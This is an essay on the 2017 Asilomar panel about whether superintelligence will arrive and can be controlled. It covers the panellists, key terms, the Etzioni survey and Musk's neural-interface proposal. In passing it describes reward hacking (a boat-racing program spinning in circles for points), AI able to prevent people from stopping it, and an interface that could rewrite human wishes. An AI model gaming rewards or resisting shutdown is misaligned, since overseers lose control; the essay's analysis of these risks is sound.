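# The 2017 Asilomar Panel on Whether Superintelligence Will Arrive and Can Be Controlled

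## The session at Asilomar, its speakers and its terms

On the afternoon of Saturday 7 January 2017, nine people met on stage at Asilomar, a conference centre on the central California coast, to discuss what would happen if researchers built a machine as capable as a person. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, Ray Kurzweil and Jaan Tallinn came from the technology business. Stuart Russell and Bart Selman were academic computer scientists, Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers were philosophers, and Sam Harris was a neuroscientist and author. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), moderated. The question on the programme was "If we succeed in building human-level AGI, then what are likely outcomes?", and a second one followed it: what would we like to happen? AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another name for human-level AI. The session's title, "Superintelligence: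 Science or fiction?", refers to what might follow AGI, an intellect far beyond any human one.

The panel opened with about three minutes of questions that called for "yes", "no" or "it's complicated", according to Pepping (2017) in *AI Superintelligence*. It then covered timescales, ways of slowing things down, risks and what to do about them, and the upsides. With nine panelists and that many topics, there was little room for anybody to finish an argument. Chalmers, one of the nine, calls the panel "very male and very crowded" in *conversations, debates, and panels*, a page of his own recordings, and adds that "it didn't really work".

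People probably still remember the panel mainly because of its speakers. They included the head of the laboratory whose program had recently beaten one of the world's best Go players, a co-founder of a rival laboratory, and the philosopher whose book had made worrying about superintelligence respectable. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), a New York Times account of Silicon Valley's quarrel over AI, describes the panel in one of its scenes. The meeting was private, but the organisers soon put a video of the panel online, so outsiders could judge it for themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) listed the panel first among the recordings.

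### The conference

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that Tegmark and Tallinn helped found, works on existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its first AI conference, held in Puerto Rico in 2015, produced open letters on beneficial AI and on autonomous weapons. The follow-up at Asilomar came after a workshop for researchers who held the institute's grants. It ran from a reception on the evening of Thursday 5 January to lunch on Sunday 8 January 2017, and more than a hundred people attended. Geneticists had met at the same place in 1975 to consider whether their experiments might harm the world.

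Most of the programme had nothing to do with superintelligence. Friday covered economics and law, and Sunday covered policy and ethics. On Saturday morning the guests discussed whether, when and how human-level AI would arrive, with talks by Hassabis, Kurzweil and Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook. The panel that closed that morning included LeCun and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI. Both were sceptical of fears about superintelligence. LeCun had been at a dinner in 2014 where, as Metz reports, the Facebook side tried to talk Musk out of his fears, and Etzioni told a gathering in 2018 that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. Neither man sat on the afternoon panel, so its nine members were a selected group, and their near-agreement that superintelligence was possible is weaker evidence of the field's opinion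 than their fame might suggest.

The psychiatrist Scott Siskind, a guest at the conference, published his impressions on his blog, Slate Star Codex, a month later. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* describes the meeting as partly a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. Half in jest, Siskind saw the order of events as a tactic that let researchers come for the sessions on jobs and weapons, then tell their friends that they had merely happened to be in the area when Musk talked about superintelligence. In one well-received talk, the speaker described a postdoc who hid his interest in AI safety from his professor, only to learn that the professor was hiding the same interest from everybody else. Siskind's reading fits the timetable and explains some of the panel's tone. For part of the audience, the novelty was hearing eminent people discuss the subject in front of colleagues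 at all.

The superintelligence session lasted from three until six. Three talks preceded the panel. The programme listed Shane Legg first, a founder of DeepMind whose doctoral thesis had proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence, then Bostrom, then Tallinn. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, his centre at Oxford, Bostrom spoke about how the problem of controlling advanced AI interacts with strategy for governing it, and what part openness plays. After the nine-member panel, a second panel discussed the technical research agenda. It included Legg, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later the head of Anthropic.

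Guests had an informal promise of confidentiality, which the organisers called a "FrieNDA". In *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), the institute's page for the event, Ariel Conn wrote that the institute would post videos and slides only with the speaker's approval. She posted both for Bostrom's and Tallinn's talks, but neither for Legg's. Siskind explained that conference policy also discouraged guests from reporting who had said what, so that nobody had to worry about seeing their words in print. As a result, written accounts by people in the room give little detail, and the video is the main record of the panel.

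The conference's main product was the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines on research, ethics and long-term risk. At least 90% of participants supported each one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

### The nine panellists

Two of the nine panelists had helped found companies that were trying to build general AI. Demis Hassabis was co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google. He had designed video games before taking a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. He was the panelist most likely to face the panel's question in practice. Elon Musk ran the rocket company SpaceX and the electric-car maker Tesla, and in 2015 he had helped found OpenAI. According to Metz, OpenAI aimed to create superintelligence with safeguards to keep it from getting out of control. Musk had also been the most public of those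 alarmed about AI. In 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Ray Kurzweil also worked for Google, where he led a team working on machine intelligence and language understanding. He had invented the first reading machine that turned print into speech for blind people, and his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made him the best-known optimist about machines that surpass humans.

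The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute. The panel took much of its vocabulary from his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), in which he compared humanity before an explosion of machine intelligence to small children playing with a bomb. The Financial Times reported in *Artificial intelligence* (2016) that the book caused a stir among academics and, more surprisingly, reached the New York Times bestseller list.

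Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had written the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig, so he was hard to dismiss as an outsider. He directed the Center for Human-Compatible AI and studied how a machine might learn what people want. Bart Selman, of Cornell, was the other working AI researcher among the academics. He had co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the researchers' professional body. Earlier in the week he had sat on two workshop panels, one on whether anyone would ever build human-level AI and one on how fast it would then improve.

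David Chalmers, of New York University, was known for the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why brain processes come with any experience at all. He had also worked with neural networks as a doctoral student, and he recalls describing the key idea of the singularity on Australian television in 1996, before he had heard the word. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist, bestselling author and podcast host, had given a widely advertised talk a few months earlier titled "Can we build AI without losing control over it?"

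Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing service Kazaa, spent part of the resulting fortune on the study of existential risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees*, he co-founded the host institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and gave money to Bostrom's institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A biography for *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* (2020) adds that he had been an investor director of Hassabis's company, DeepMind.

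Others on the stage were also connected through funding or organising the conference. Conn thanks five sponsors: Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project and an MIT research centre. Musk had also given the institute $10 million in 2015. Russell, Selman and Tegmark sat on the scientific organising committee. So five of the ten people on the stage, counting the moderator, had helped to pay for the conference or plan it. Nothing suggests that anyone moderated their opinions because of these ties, and Musk and Tallinn gave money because they were already worried. But the ties do mean that the nine panellists were closer to a circle of acquaintances than to a cross-section of experts.

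### What AI could do in January 2017

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was on everybody's mind. Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe, so a program cannot win by trying every line of play, and even leading researchers had expected machines to need another ten years or so. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. That March it beat Lee Sedol, the strongest player of the previous decade, four games to one. Bostrom (2017), in *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, his slides for the Asilomar session, contrasted Lee's prediction before the match that he would win "by a near landslide" with his admission during it that he was in shock.

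The story is fair evidence that experts had underestimated AI once, but it is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because AlphaGo could only play Go. It could not explain its moves, and its makers could not simply read the reasons from its network, the millions of numerical connection strengths that training had adjusted. Siskind heard at the conference that DeepMind employed a Go master to help its programmers interpret the program's decisions. He also heard that AlphaGo had improved a good deal since the Lee match and was winning with moves that human masters had dismissed for centuries.

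AI's record was more uneven in other areas. Tesla's driver-assistance software had been in use during a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016. In January 2017 no existing product much resembled human-level AI, the panel's subject. Nothing resembled today's chatbots either, and the transformer, the network design they run on, appeared in print only five months after the conference.

### The terms

The words "across the board" make *human-level AI* a demanding standard. A single system would have to draft a lease and then learn an unfamiliar card game from the printed rules, as one reasonably able person could. A program that did one superbly but could not attempt the other would not qualify. The term leaves open whether the standard is an average person or the best in each field. The difference matters because a machine that matches the best researchers is much nearer to the next stage than one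 that matches a typical office worker.

*Superintelligence* is Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think About Better-Than-Human Artificial Intelligence*, the Marketing AI Institute's report of the panel, quotes an earlier wording, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", social skills included. A pocket calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic but is not superintelligent. A system that designed better drugs than the best chemists and struck better bargains than the best diplomats would be closer to superintelligence.

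*Takeoff* means the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, and the disagreement is over how long it would take. If a laboratory finishes a human-level system in March and by April the system outclasses every research institute in the world, the takeoff is fast, lasting days or weeks. If the same change takes almost two decades, it is slow. The length matters because a slow takeoff leaves time to notice mistakes and pass laws.

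The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves the design of AI, so that each gain speeds the next. If a system needs a year to design a successor that works twice as fast, that successor needs six months for the same job, the next needs three, and so on. The total never exceeds two years, however many generations follow. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the one before, every generation takes a full year and progress does not accelerate. The term was in use at Asilomar before the panel met, in the title of one of Selman's workshop panels, "Recursive self-improvement: fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?" When the writer Martin Ford asked Bostrom about the idea in a later interview, Bostrom called it one scenario among others.

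The *control problem* is how to make sure that a system more capable than its makers still does what they want. Metz gives a small example from OpenAI, where researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. Because the reward did not match what the researchers wanted, the program collected points by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats instead of racing. In a game this is harmless, because people can see the fault and stop the program. The control problem proper begins when they might not see the fault, or when the system is capable enough to prevent them from stopping it.

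One approach is *value alignment*, which means designing a system so that its goals match human values. Nobody can write those values down completely, so *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (Krakovna, 2017) lists several proposals for having the machine learn them instead. Russell proposed that it learn from human behaviour. Owain Evans, of Bostrom's institute, pointed out that this behaviour is often inconsistent and falls short of what people want, so the machine would also have to allow for human error.

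Even a good technical answer might go unused. After hearing the political scientists at the conference, Siskind noted that if two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to arrive gains a decisive lead, both will probably skip the safety tests. On the panel, mainly Bostrom and Hassabis worried about this *first-mover advantage*.

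## The opening questions: is superintelligence possible, will it come, is it wanted

Tegmark opened by asking the whole panel three questions: is superintelligence possible, will it actually happen, and would you like it to happen? The panelists passed a microphone along and answered in a word or two. The Marketing AI Institute gives the fullest written account of the answers, while Metz describes the first round as a scene. Neither gives any panelist's short answer to the third question, so the table's column for that question uses remarks from later in the session, as reported by Big Think, an online magazine, and 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017), a blog post. A dash marks a missing answer.

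| Panelist | Is it possible? | Will it happen? | Is it wanted? (nearest later remark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Yes | "Probably" | – |
| David Chalmers | Yes | Yes | A world of AIs without consciousness would be among the worst outcomes |
| Sam Harris | Yes | Yes, unless a catastrophe prevents it | People suffer from having too little intelligence, for instance to cure cancer |
| Demis Hassabis | Yes | Yes | – |
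| Ray Kurzweil | Yes | Yes | Even perfectly safe AI could turn out badly for political reasons |
| Elon Musk | "No", as a joke | Another joke, or the same one | People must work out which world with superintelligence they would like to live in |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | – |
| Bart Selman | Yes | Yes | – |
| Jaan Tallinn | Yes | Yes | – |

Accounts differ on when Musk joked. Metz writes that each panelist said "Yes" when asked whether superintelligence was possible until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No", and that the audience laughed because everyone knew he thought it both possible and very dangerous. The Marketing AI Institute places a joke at the next question, reporting that everybody said "yes" without hesitation except "a clearly joking Musk" and Bostrom, who said "probably". 33rd Square describes Musk playing to the crowd later still, when Tegmark asked how soon superintelligence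 would follow human-level AI. Perhaps he joked more than once, or perhaps a reporter attached the joke to the wrong question. Nobody in the room seems to have taken him for a dissenter, and later in the session he said that we are headed for "either superintelligence or civilization ending".

All nine panelists agreed that superintelligence is possible. Asked whether it will happen, seven said yes (Harris with an exception), one said "probably" and one answered with a joke. The second question is much harder, because superintelligence is possible as long as no law of nature forbids it, while predicting its arrival means forecasting money, politics and luck as well as science. It is odd that the panelists answered the second question almost as easily as the first.

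### The argument for eventual arrival

The panelists gave one-word answers without reasons. The Marketing AI Institute's article argues that human intelligence is an engineering problem rather than a philosophical one and that processing power has no physical ceiling, so a superintelligent machine can appear given enough time. Chalmers gave a fuller version of the argument two years after the panel, in a public debate with the philosopher Daniel Dennett published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019). The combined argument is roughly that the brain is a physical system, so nothing in principle prevents people from building another physical system that does what the brain does. People have strong reasons to keep improving their machines and will do so unless something stops them. On this argument, machines will eventually surpass us, but the date is uncertain.

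Few people who work on AI dispute that the brain is a physical system. Tegmark calls the opposite view, that only living organisms can be intelligent, "carbon chauvinism". In Big Think's *Is AI a species-level threat to humanity?*, he blames it for people dismissing superintelligence as science fiction. Dennett was the sceptic in the debate, yet he agreed that there are "no secret ingredients" and described people as "robots made of robots made of robots". He was speaking of conscious machines, whose possibility is, if anything, harder to accept than that of intelligent ones.

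A critic can accept that the brain is physical and still deny that a digital computer is the right sort of physical thing, since a simulation can lack the effects of the real thing, as a simulated storm gets nobody wet. This objection has some force against machine consciousness but much less against machine intelligence, because a computer's answer to a sum is a real answer. Chalmers, in an interview that Commonweal quotes, treats intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, given its inputs.

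The panel's question concerned an intellect far beyond ours. Even if a machine could match the brain, such an intellect would be impossible if people were already near the limit of what any mind can achieve. Chalmers thinks we are far from that limit because the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived occupy only "the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds, though this is more of a picture than an argument. Go offers a little evidence that human skill can fall well short of what is attainable even after a very long effort. Brilliant people had competed at it for centuries, yet after AlphaGo the champion Ke Jie concluded that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go", a remark that Siskind quotes on Slate Star Codex. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself endlessly and learn from every result. Nobody can practise diplomacy that way,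 and we don't know how much better than the best human diplomat it is possible to be.

The claim that progress will continue is less well supported than the claim about the brain. The Marketing AI Institute assumes that processing power has no physical limit, but the argument only requires the limit to be well above the brain's processing power. The historical record is a more serious problem. John Brockman, the literary agent who moderated the debate, recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build intelligent computers, frightened the Americans and then came to nothing. He lost interest in AI in the 1980s and returned to it only when AlphaGo appeared.

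Selman made the same point about his own field a few weeks after Asilomar. In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said that earlier periods of exciting progress in AI "did not continue", and that it would be incorrect to assume either that researchers will reach superhuman AI or that some limit will stop them. He added that it was not clear "if we'll ever reach" such things. On stage, if the Marketing AI Institute is right, he had said "yes" without hesitation. He may have been answering a quick question in the spirit in which Tegmark asked it, but his panel answer alone makes him seem more certain than he was.

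A stall would only delay superintelligence, as Brockman's own story suggests, but a decision not to build it could prevent its arrival. Dennett gave the example of a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible but which nobody will ever build, because it would cost too much and serve no sensible purpose. He put many imagined AI projects in the same class. He said we already have plenty of conscious agents and need intelligent tools, "not artificial colleagues". Chalmers called this a beautiful vision but doubted that it was realistic. He said Tesla's navigation system had long shown drivers a route and left the driving to them, until the company added a button that let the car follow the route itself. He expected the same shift to autonomy in war and on the stock market, where anyone who kept a slow human in the loop would lose to someone who did not.

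Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument here. Half a bridge across the Atlantic is worthless, but half-finished AI already earns money, so each stage can pay for the next. However, the two men were arguing mostly about autonomy, and a car that changes lanes by itself is far from superintelligence. The exchange gives good reason to think that people will not stop developing AI for lack of incentive, but it does not show whether they will reach superintelligence.

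Continued progress does not guarantee that machines will reach any particular level of ability. If one year's work adds ten points on some scale, the next year's adds five, the next two and a half, and so on, the total keeps rising but never reaches twenty. Chalmers's response is recursive self-improvement, an idea that he traces in *The Singularity* (2010) to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. He thinks the process could continue until machines are as far beyond us in intelligence as we are beyond a mouse.

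But each system could improve on the last by a smaller margin, so that the chain continues indefinitely with little total improvement. Reaching superintelligence requires the gains to stay large enough, and in 2017 there was little evidence either way about their size. The recursive argument therefore makes the arrival of superintelligence plausible but not certain, and roughly the same is true of Good's idea as a claim about speed.

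Harris's exception and Bostrom's "probably" deserve more weight than a round of quick answers could give them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year there is a 2% chance that somebody builds superintelligence and a 0.5% chance that a catastrophe ends the attempt for good. One of the two will happen eventually, but superintelligence comes first only 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) of the time, or four times in five, which "probably" describes fairly. If the yearly risk of catastrophe were as high as the yearly chance of success, the odds would be even. Musk's choice between superintelligence and the end of civilisation is the same idea without numbers, and it leaves out the case in which progress peters out and civilisation carries on.

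Much of the agreement on stage arose because Tegmark's question of whether superintelligence will come had no deadline. Somebody who expected it in 2040 and somebody who expected it in 2300 could both have answered "yes". Chalmers told the audience in 2019 that superintelligence was not going to happen in twenty years or in fifty, and his answer on whether human-level AI would come this century was "Maybe".

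### Chalmers and the world with nobody in it

Most of the panelists' known remarks about wanting superintelligence were conditional. Bostrom expected that successfully controlling AI would lead to "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Dafoe and Russell, quotes this line to show that Bostrom, whom critics called a doom-monger, had thought about the benefits. Selman told Conn that AI was "not something we should stop" and that people should embrace it in a well-considered way. Harris, according to Big Think, argued that if more intelligence would help us cure diseases such as cancer, we are already suffering for lack of it. But the ethicist Patrick Lin, who was in the audience, recalls in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) that Harris also imagined God handing down a perfect AI and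 said that people could still misuse it.

Chalmers raised a different worry, which would remain even if nobody misused the machines and they never malfunctioned. In remarks quoted in Big Think's *Automation Nightmare*, he said that people who discuss superintelligence often assume the machines will be conscious, but he thought they might not be. In that case we could end up with "a whole world populated by super human level AGIs, none of whom is conscious", which he called "a massive failure mode".

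Chalmers's argument has two premises. The first, which rests on his hard problem of consciousness, is that intelligence can exist without experience. In 80,000 Hours' *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, he says that, on the face of it, all the processing we find in a brain could "go on in the dark in a robot". The second is that a life without subjective experience has no meaning or value for the one who lives it. Chalmers did not try to prove this on stage but said that people with a wide variety of views accept it. It follows from these premises that a world inhabited only by unconscious machines contains nothing of value, however intelligent they are and whatever they build. He described this as a zero outcome, perhaps not terribly negative but still among the worst possible.

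Those last two descriptions are slightly at odds. If an empty world scores zero, a world full of suffering scores less, and many such worlds are possible. Zero is among the worst scores only in comparison with the long and happy future that people or their successors could have had. A reader who cares more about preventing misery than about creating happiness will not find the empty world so terrible, and might even prefer it to a world of conscious machines whose lives go badly.

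The argument also applies with full force only if machines replace people, an assumption it leaves unstated. If people are still alive and unconscious machines, such as Dennett's intelligent tools, do their work, the world has as much experience in it as before, and probably more of the pleasant kind. Tegmark makes the assumption explicit in his book *Life 3.0*. According to IEEE Spectrum, the book's worst case is that humanity dies out and highly intelligent AI without consciousness takes over, leaving the universe a "waste of space".

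Chalmers suggested that there may be "an imperative to create human-like AGI", because we have no complete theory of consciousness and can be most confident that it is present in beings like ourselves. Big Think wondered whether the project is doomed, since we do not understand what we want to reproduce. That seems hasty, because people can copy things they do not understand, and Chalmers's point was about which design would leave us least in doubt that an AI is conscious.

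A better objection is that "human-like" is ambiguous. A machine that talks like a person may resemble a person in no other way. Dennett complained at the debate about what he called the "Disneyfication" of AI, giving machines a superficial human manner that deceives users about how much the machines understand. For Chalmers's remedy to work, a machine would have to resemble us in whatever it is about a brain that produces experience. Nobody knows what that is, so we would not know how much of the brain to copy.

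Siskind came across a small example of the difficulty elsewhere at the conference. A few people raised, perhaps as a joke, the ethical treatment of reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn by reward and penalty. An expert told them that the problem was trivial, because adding 20 to every reward, so that +10 and −10 become +30 and +10, leaves the program behaving as before without any penalties. Siskind was not sure whether this would change the program's experience, if it had any, and we cannot find out by watching its behaviour if that is the same in both cases.

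An engineer might reply that consciousness hardly matters here, because safety depends on behaviour. A chess program does not need to feel anything to win. Dafoe and Russell argue similarly that the larger danger comes from releasing a powerful optimising process more intelligent than the people who chose its objectives, and "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". A machine without felt desires can still be very good at achieving a goal its makers gave it by mistake. On this view, the panel's discussion of consciousness took time away from the control problem.

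The reply is right about safety, and Chalmers would presumably accept it. In the debate with Dennett, he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, warned that a very intelligent system would probably achieve whatever goals it had, and listed consciousness as a separate question. But Tegmark had asked what the panel would like to happen, and safety is only part of that. If people survive and stay in charge, it may even be better that the machines feel nothing, since switching them off would then not wrong them. If people hand the world over to machines, or copy their minds into computers in the hope of living on there, whether this is worth doing depends on whether the machines are conscious. How much Chalmers's worry matters therefore depends on how likely one thinks replacement is, and the panel did not compare estimates of that.

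His remedy could also make AI less safe. 33rd Square reports that Kurzweil told the panel that human-level AI is by definition human, and that making it ethical is the same problem as making people ethical. He seems to have meant this partly as reassurance. But people have not solved that problem for themselves, and a machine modeled closely on humans might have human ambition and resentment.

### How much the agreement is worth

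Andrew Ng, another well-known sceptic, was missing from the afternoon panel along with LeCun and Etzioni. Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, had compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He sat on Friday's panel about automation, according to the conference schedule in Conn. The organisers may have had an innocent reason for leaving the three off Saturday afternoon's panel, such as the need to spread guests across the programme. But Hassabis sat on both of Saturday's main panels, morning and afternoon, so the organisers had no rule against using a person twice.

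It is less clear that the absentees would have said "no", since somebody can think that superintelligence will come one day and still think it silly to worry about it now. Hassabis, who was on the panel, is a mild example. He said "yes" with the others and later told Metz that Musk's views were extreme, though he thought the same of Mark Zuckerberg's opposing views. A sceptic on stage would probably have changed the discussion of risk more than the opening count.

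Etzioni had surveyed AI researchers about when they expected superintelligence. In March 2016, the month AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent his anonymous questionnaire to 193 of its Fellows, people with a long record of important work in the field. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that 80 Fellows (41%) replied. None chose "in the next 10 years", six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose "never".

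Etzioni added the last two groups together, reported that 92.5% of experts put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that they did not regard it as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell objected that he had never asked the experts whether it was one. Russell had himself ticked "more than 25 years" on the questionnaire and was surprised to be counted as unconcerned. Bostrom, too, had written that the expert forecasts he collected put too little probability on late dates. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that climate change will also do most of its damage more than 25 years from now, and that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable.

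Their alternative headline also overstates things, since expecting something is different from thinking it inevitable. The questionnaire itself was crude. "More than 25 years" covers both 2042 and 2500, and respondents had to pick one date when most of them presumably had a range in mind. More than half of the Fellows did not reply. In his answer of 2 November 2016, Etzioni stood by the value of his data but apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

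The 25% of survey respondents who said "never" are the most useful figure for judging the panel, though both sides passed over it quickly. If nine people were picked at random from a large group in which a quarter held that opinion, the chance that none of them would say "never" is 0.75⁹, which is about 7.5%, or one in thirteen. Agreement like the panel's could therefore have come about by luck, but the organisers chose people who were already interested in the subject, which is a much better explanation. The comparison is rough because the Fellows surveyed were mostly academics of long standing, and some may have changed their minds in the ten months after AlphaGo's victory.

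The Fellows who said "never" may have been wrong. Dafoe and Russell recount how Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But the example is unrepresentative, because people rarely retell the cases in which an expert called something impossible and was right.

One of the Fellows, quoted in Brown's report on the survey, gave a reason. Programs could compete with people at single tasks, and sometimes excel, "but the world is not neatly compartmentalized into single-problem questions". Etzioni also pointed to the weakness of the programs of the time. He told Inverse that his institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science test, taken by students of about 13, and that none of the 8,000 teams that competed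 scored above 60%. This was good evidence that superintelligence was not imminent in 2016 but poor evidence about what would happen eventually, and chatbots now pass such tests easily. The Fellow's objection has held up better because it is about breadth. Selman made a similar point on the panel when he predicted that machines would surpass people in some areas well before others.

Etzioni made his "fringe argument" remark in March 2018, at an Amazon conference in Palm Springs. Harris had been debating the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who told him that his worry about an AI arms race was "something you have made up". When the moderator asked for questions, Etzioni went up on stage and spoke against Harris for three minutes. He said the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not AI researchers.

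This description fits the Asilomar panel only in part, since Russell, Selman and Hassabis all worked on AI, and it was out of date for the field as a whole. In slides called *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that when the researchers' association studied the question in 2008 and 2009, the general view was that there was no great urgency and that the warnings came from outside AI and were perhaps "over-hyped". About five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction" of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear reasonably well. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a larger study than Etzioni's, found that nearly half of researchers wanted more safety research than there was, which is well short of a consensus but too many to call a fringe.

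The nine panelists were nearly unanimous, but Principle 19 of the 23 Asilomar principles, agreed the same weekend, begins "There being no consensus" and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. At least nine in ten participants supported it. Someone can sign it while thinking that superintelligence will never come, provided they accept that they might be mistaken.

Siskind's notes on Slate Star Codex suggest how both could happen. The conference, he wrote, was very good at creating common knowledge that everyone thought alignment research valuable, "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". An opinion is common knowledge when each person holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know. The postdoc and the professor who hid the same interest from each other shared an opinion, but it was not common knowledge.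 Once prominent people state the opinion publicly and the audience applauds, such researchers can speak openly.

Siskind was writing about the value of alignment research and the conference as a whole. He did not apply the remark to the opening round, but it fits rather well. Each panelist answered in public, in one word, after hearing the neighbours answer, in front of the people who had organised and paid for the event. The Fellows in Etzioni's survey answered alone and anonymously, and a quarter of them said "never". This does not mean that any panelist was insincere, and Bostrom, Russell, Tallinn and Musk had been saying such things for years. But the nine answers were not independent. A doubter at the end of the row, perhaps Selman with his memories of earlier stalls, would have had to disagree with everyone before him without a chance to explain why.

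## Musk and Kurzweil: joining people to the machines

About half an hour into the panel, Musk stopped joking and described the future he wanted. He saw the end of civilisation as the only alternative to superintelligence, so he thought the useful job was to choose among worlds that had it. He wanted people to keep up with the machines and stay roughly level with one another, rather than leave every decision to benevolent machines, even though that might be perfectly safe.

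### Musk's two conditions

According to Big Think, Musk told the panel that people are already cyborgs, part human and part machine, because they have phones and computers. He said he thought that being able to look things up instantly and reach millions of people online gives an ordinary person more power than the President of the United States had thirty years earlier. The comparison is loose, since the president in 1987 could not search the web but could deploy the military.

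He then described the mind in layers. The limbic system, a set of older brain structures, deals largely with emotion and drives. The cortex, the brain's outer part, does most of the reasoning. These two layers exchange information quickly. Phones and computers form a third layer, but the connection to it is poor. Musk called this a shortage of bandwidth, the amount of information a connection can carry each second. According to rough notes of the session in the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, he added that the shortage is worst "in the output". A person can take in a photograph at a glance but has to answer by talking or tapping with fingers, which Musk called "meat sticks".

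Five weeks later, at a summit in Dubai, Musk said that computers communicate at a trillion bits per second and people at about 10, according to TNW's *Elon Musk is convinced we need to become machines* (2017).

Musk concluded that a good future probably requires two things. One is a neural interface, a direct link to the cortex fast enough for the digital layer to work with the rest of the mind as smoothly as the cortex works with the limbic system. The other is access to AI for everyone, because a small group with sole access to it could become "dictators". He thought that with both, AI would follow the combined will of individual people, and society would probably be "more egalitarian than today". He repeated both conditions a quarter of an hour later, and quoted the Victorian historian Lord Acton's remark that freedom lies in spreading power and despotism in concentrating it.

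The interface is meant to keep machines from leaving people behind, and wide access is meant to keep some people from dominating the rest. Achieving one aim does not guarantee the other. If only one government had neural interfaces, its officials might keep up with the machines while everybody else lived under a tyranny.

### The bandwidth argument

A faster connection does not make anybody think faster. Suppose a woman needs ten seconds to decide what she wants from an AI system and five seconds to type it. If an implant sent her decision instantly, she would need ten seconds instead of fifteen, so she could work at most one and a half times as fast. A system that thinks a million times faster than she does would get through nearly four months' worth of her thinking in those ten seconds, far more than she could check.

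Musk never claimed that people would out-think AI. When the interviewer Lex Fridman later asked whether AI would be able to out-think us in every way, Musk answered "unequivocally yes", according to a transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*. His best reply to the objection comes from a 2018 talk quoted in organism.earth's *Elon Musk*. He said that people imagine the thinking part of them is in charge, but mostly the limbic system is, and the cortex spends most of its computing power trying to keep it happy. So a simple part of a mind can direct a much cleverer part without following its reasoning. In the best case, he said in the same talk, AI would become one more layer that serves the layers below it.

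This is a good answer to the worry about speed, since a person can benefit from a plan without understanding it. But the cortex serves the limbic system because the two evolved together in one body, where an animal whose cortex ignored hunger would have starved, and not because the link between them is fast. An AI's goals come from training, and a fast link would let it learn a person's wishes sooner without making it act on them. Even in people, the cortex doesn't always serve the limbic system's aims. Dieters go hungry on purpose, and couples use contraception, which satisfies the sex drive but prevents the reproduction that made evolution favour it. If a superintelligence served human wishes no more reliably than that, people would have a lot to worry about.

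The interface might still help with value alignment. Behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people want, as Evans had pointed out, and a rich signal from the brain could show a machine when it had misread somebody. Musk made a similarly modest claim in Dubai, saying that a fast interface "maybe solves the control problem". But a link that can also write to the brain would let a system with the wrong goals change what people want until their wishes were easy to satisfy.

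Chalmers argued in his debate with Dennett that competitors who keep a slow human in the loop will lose to those who do not. An implant would shorten the delay a person causes but not eliminate it, so a rival could still gain by cutting the person out.

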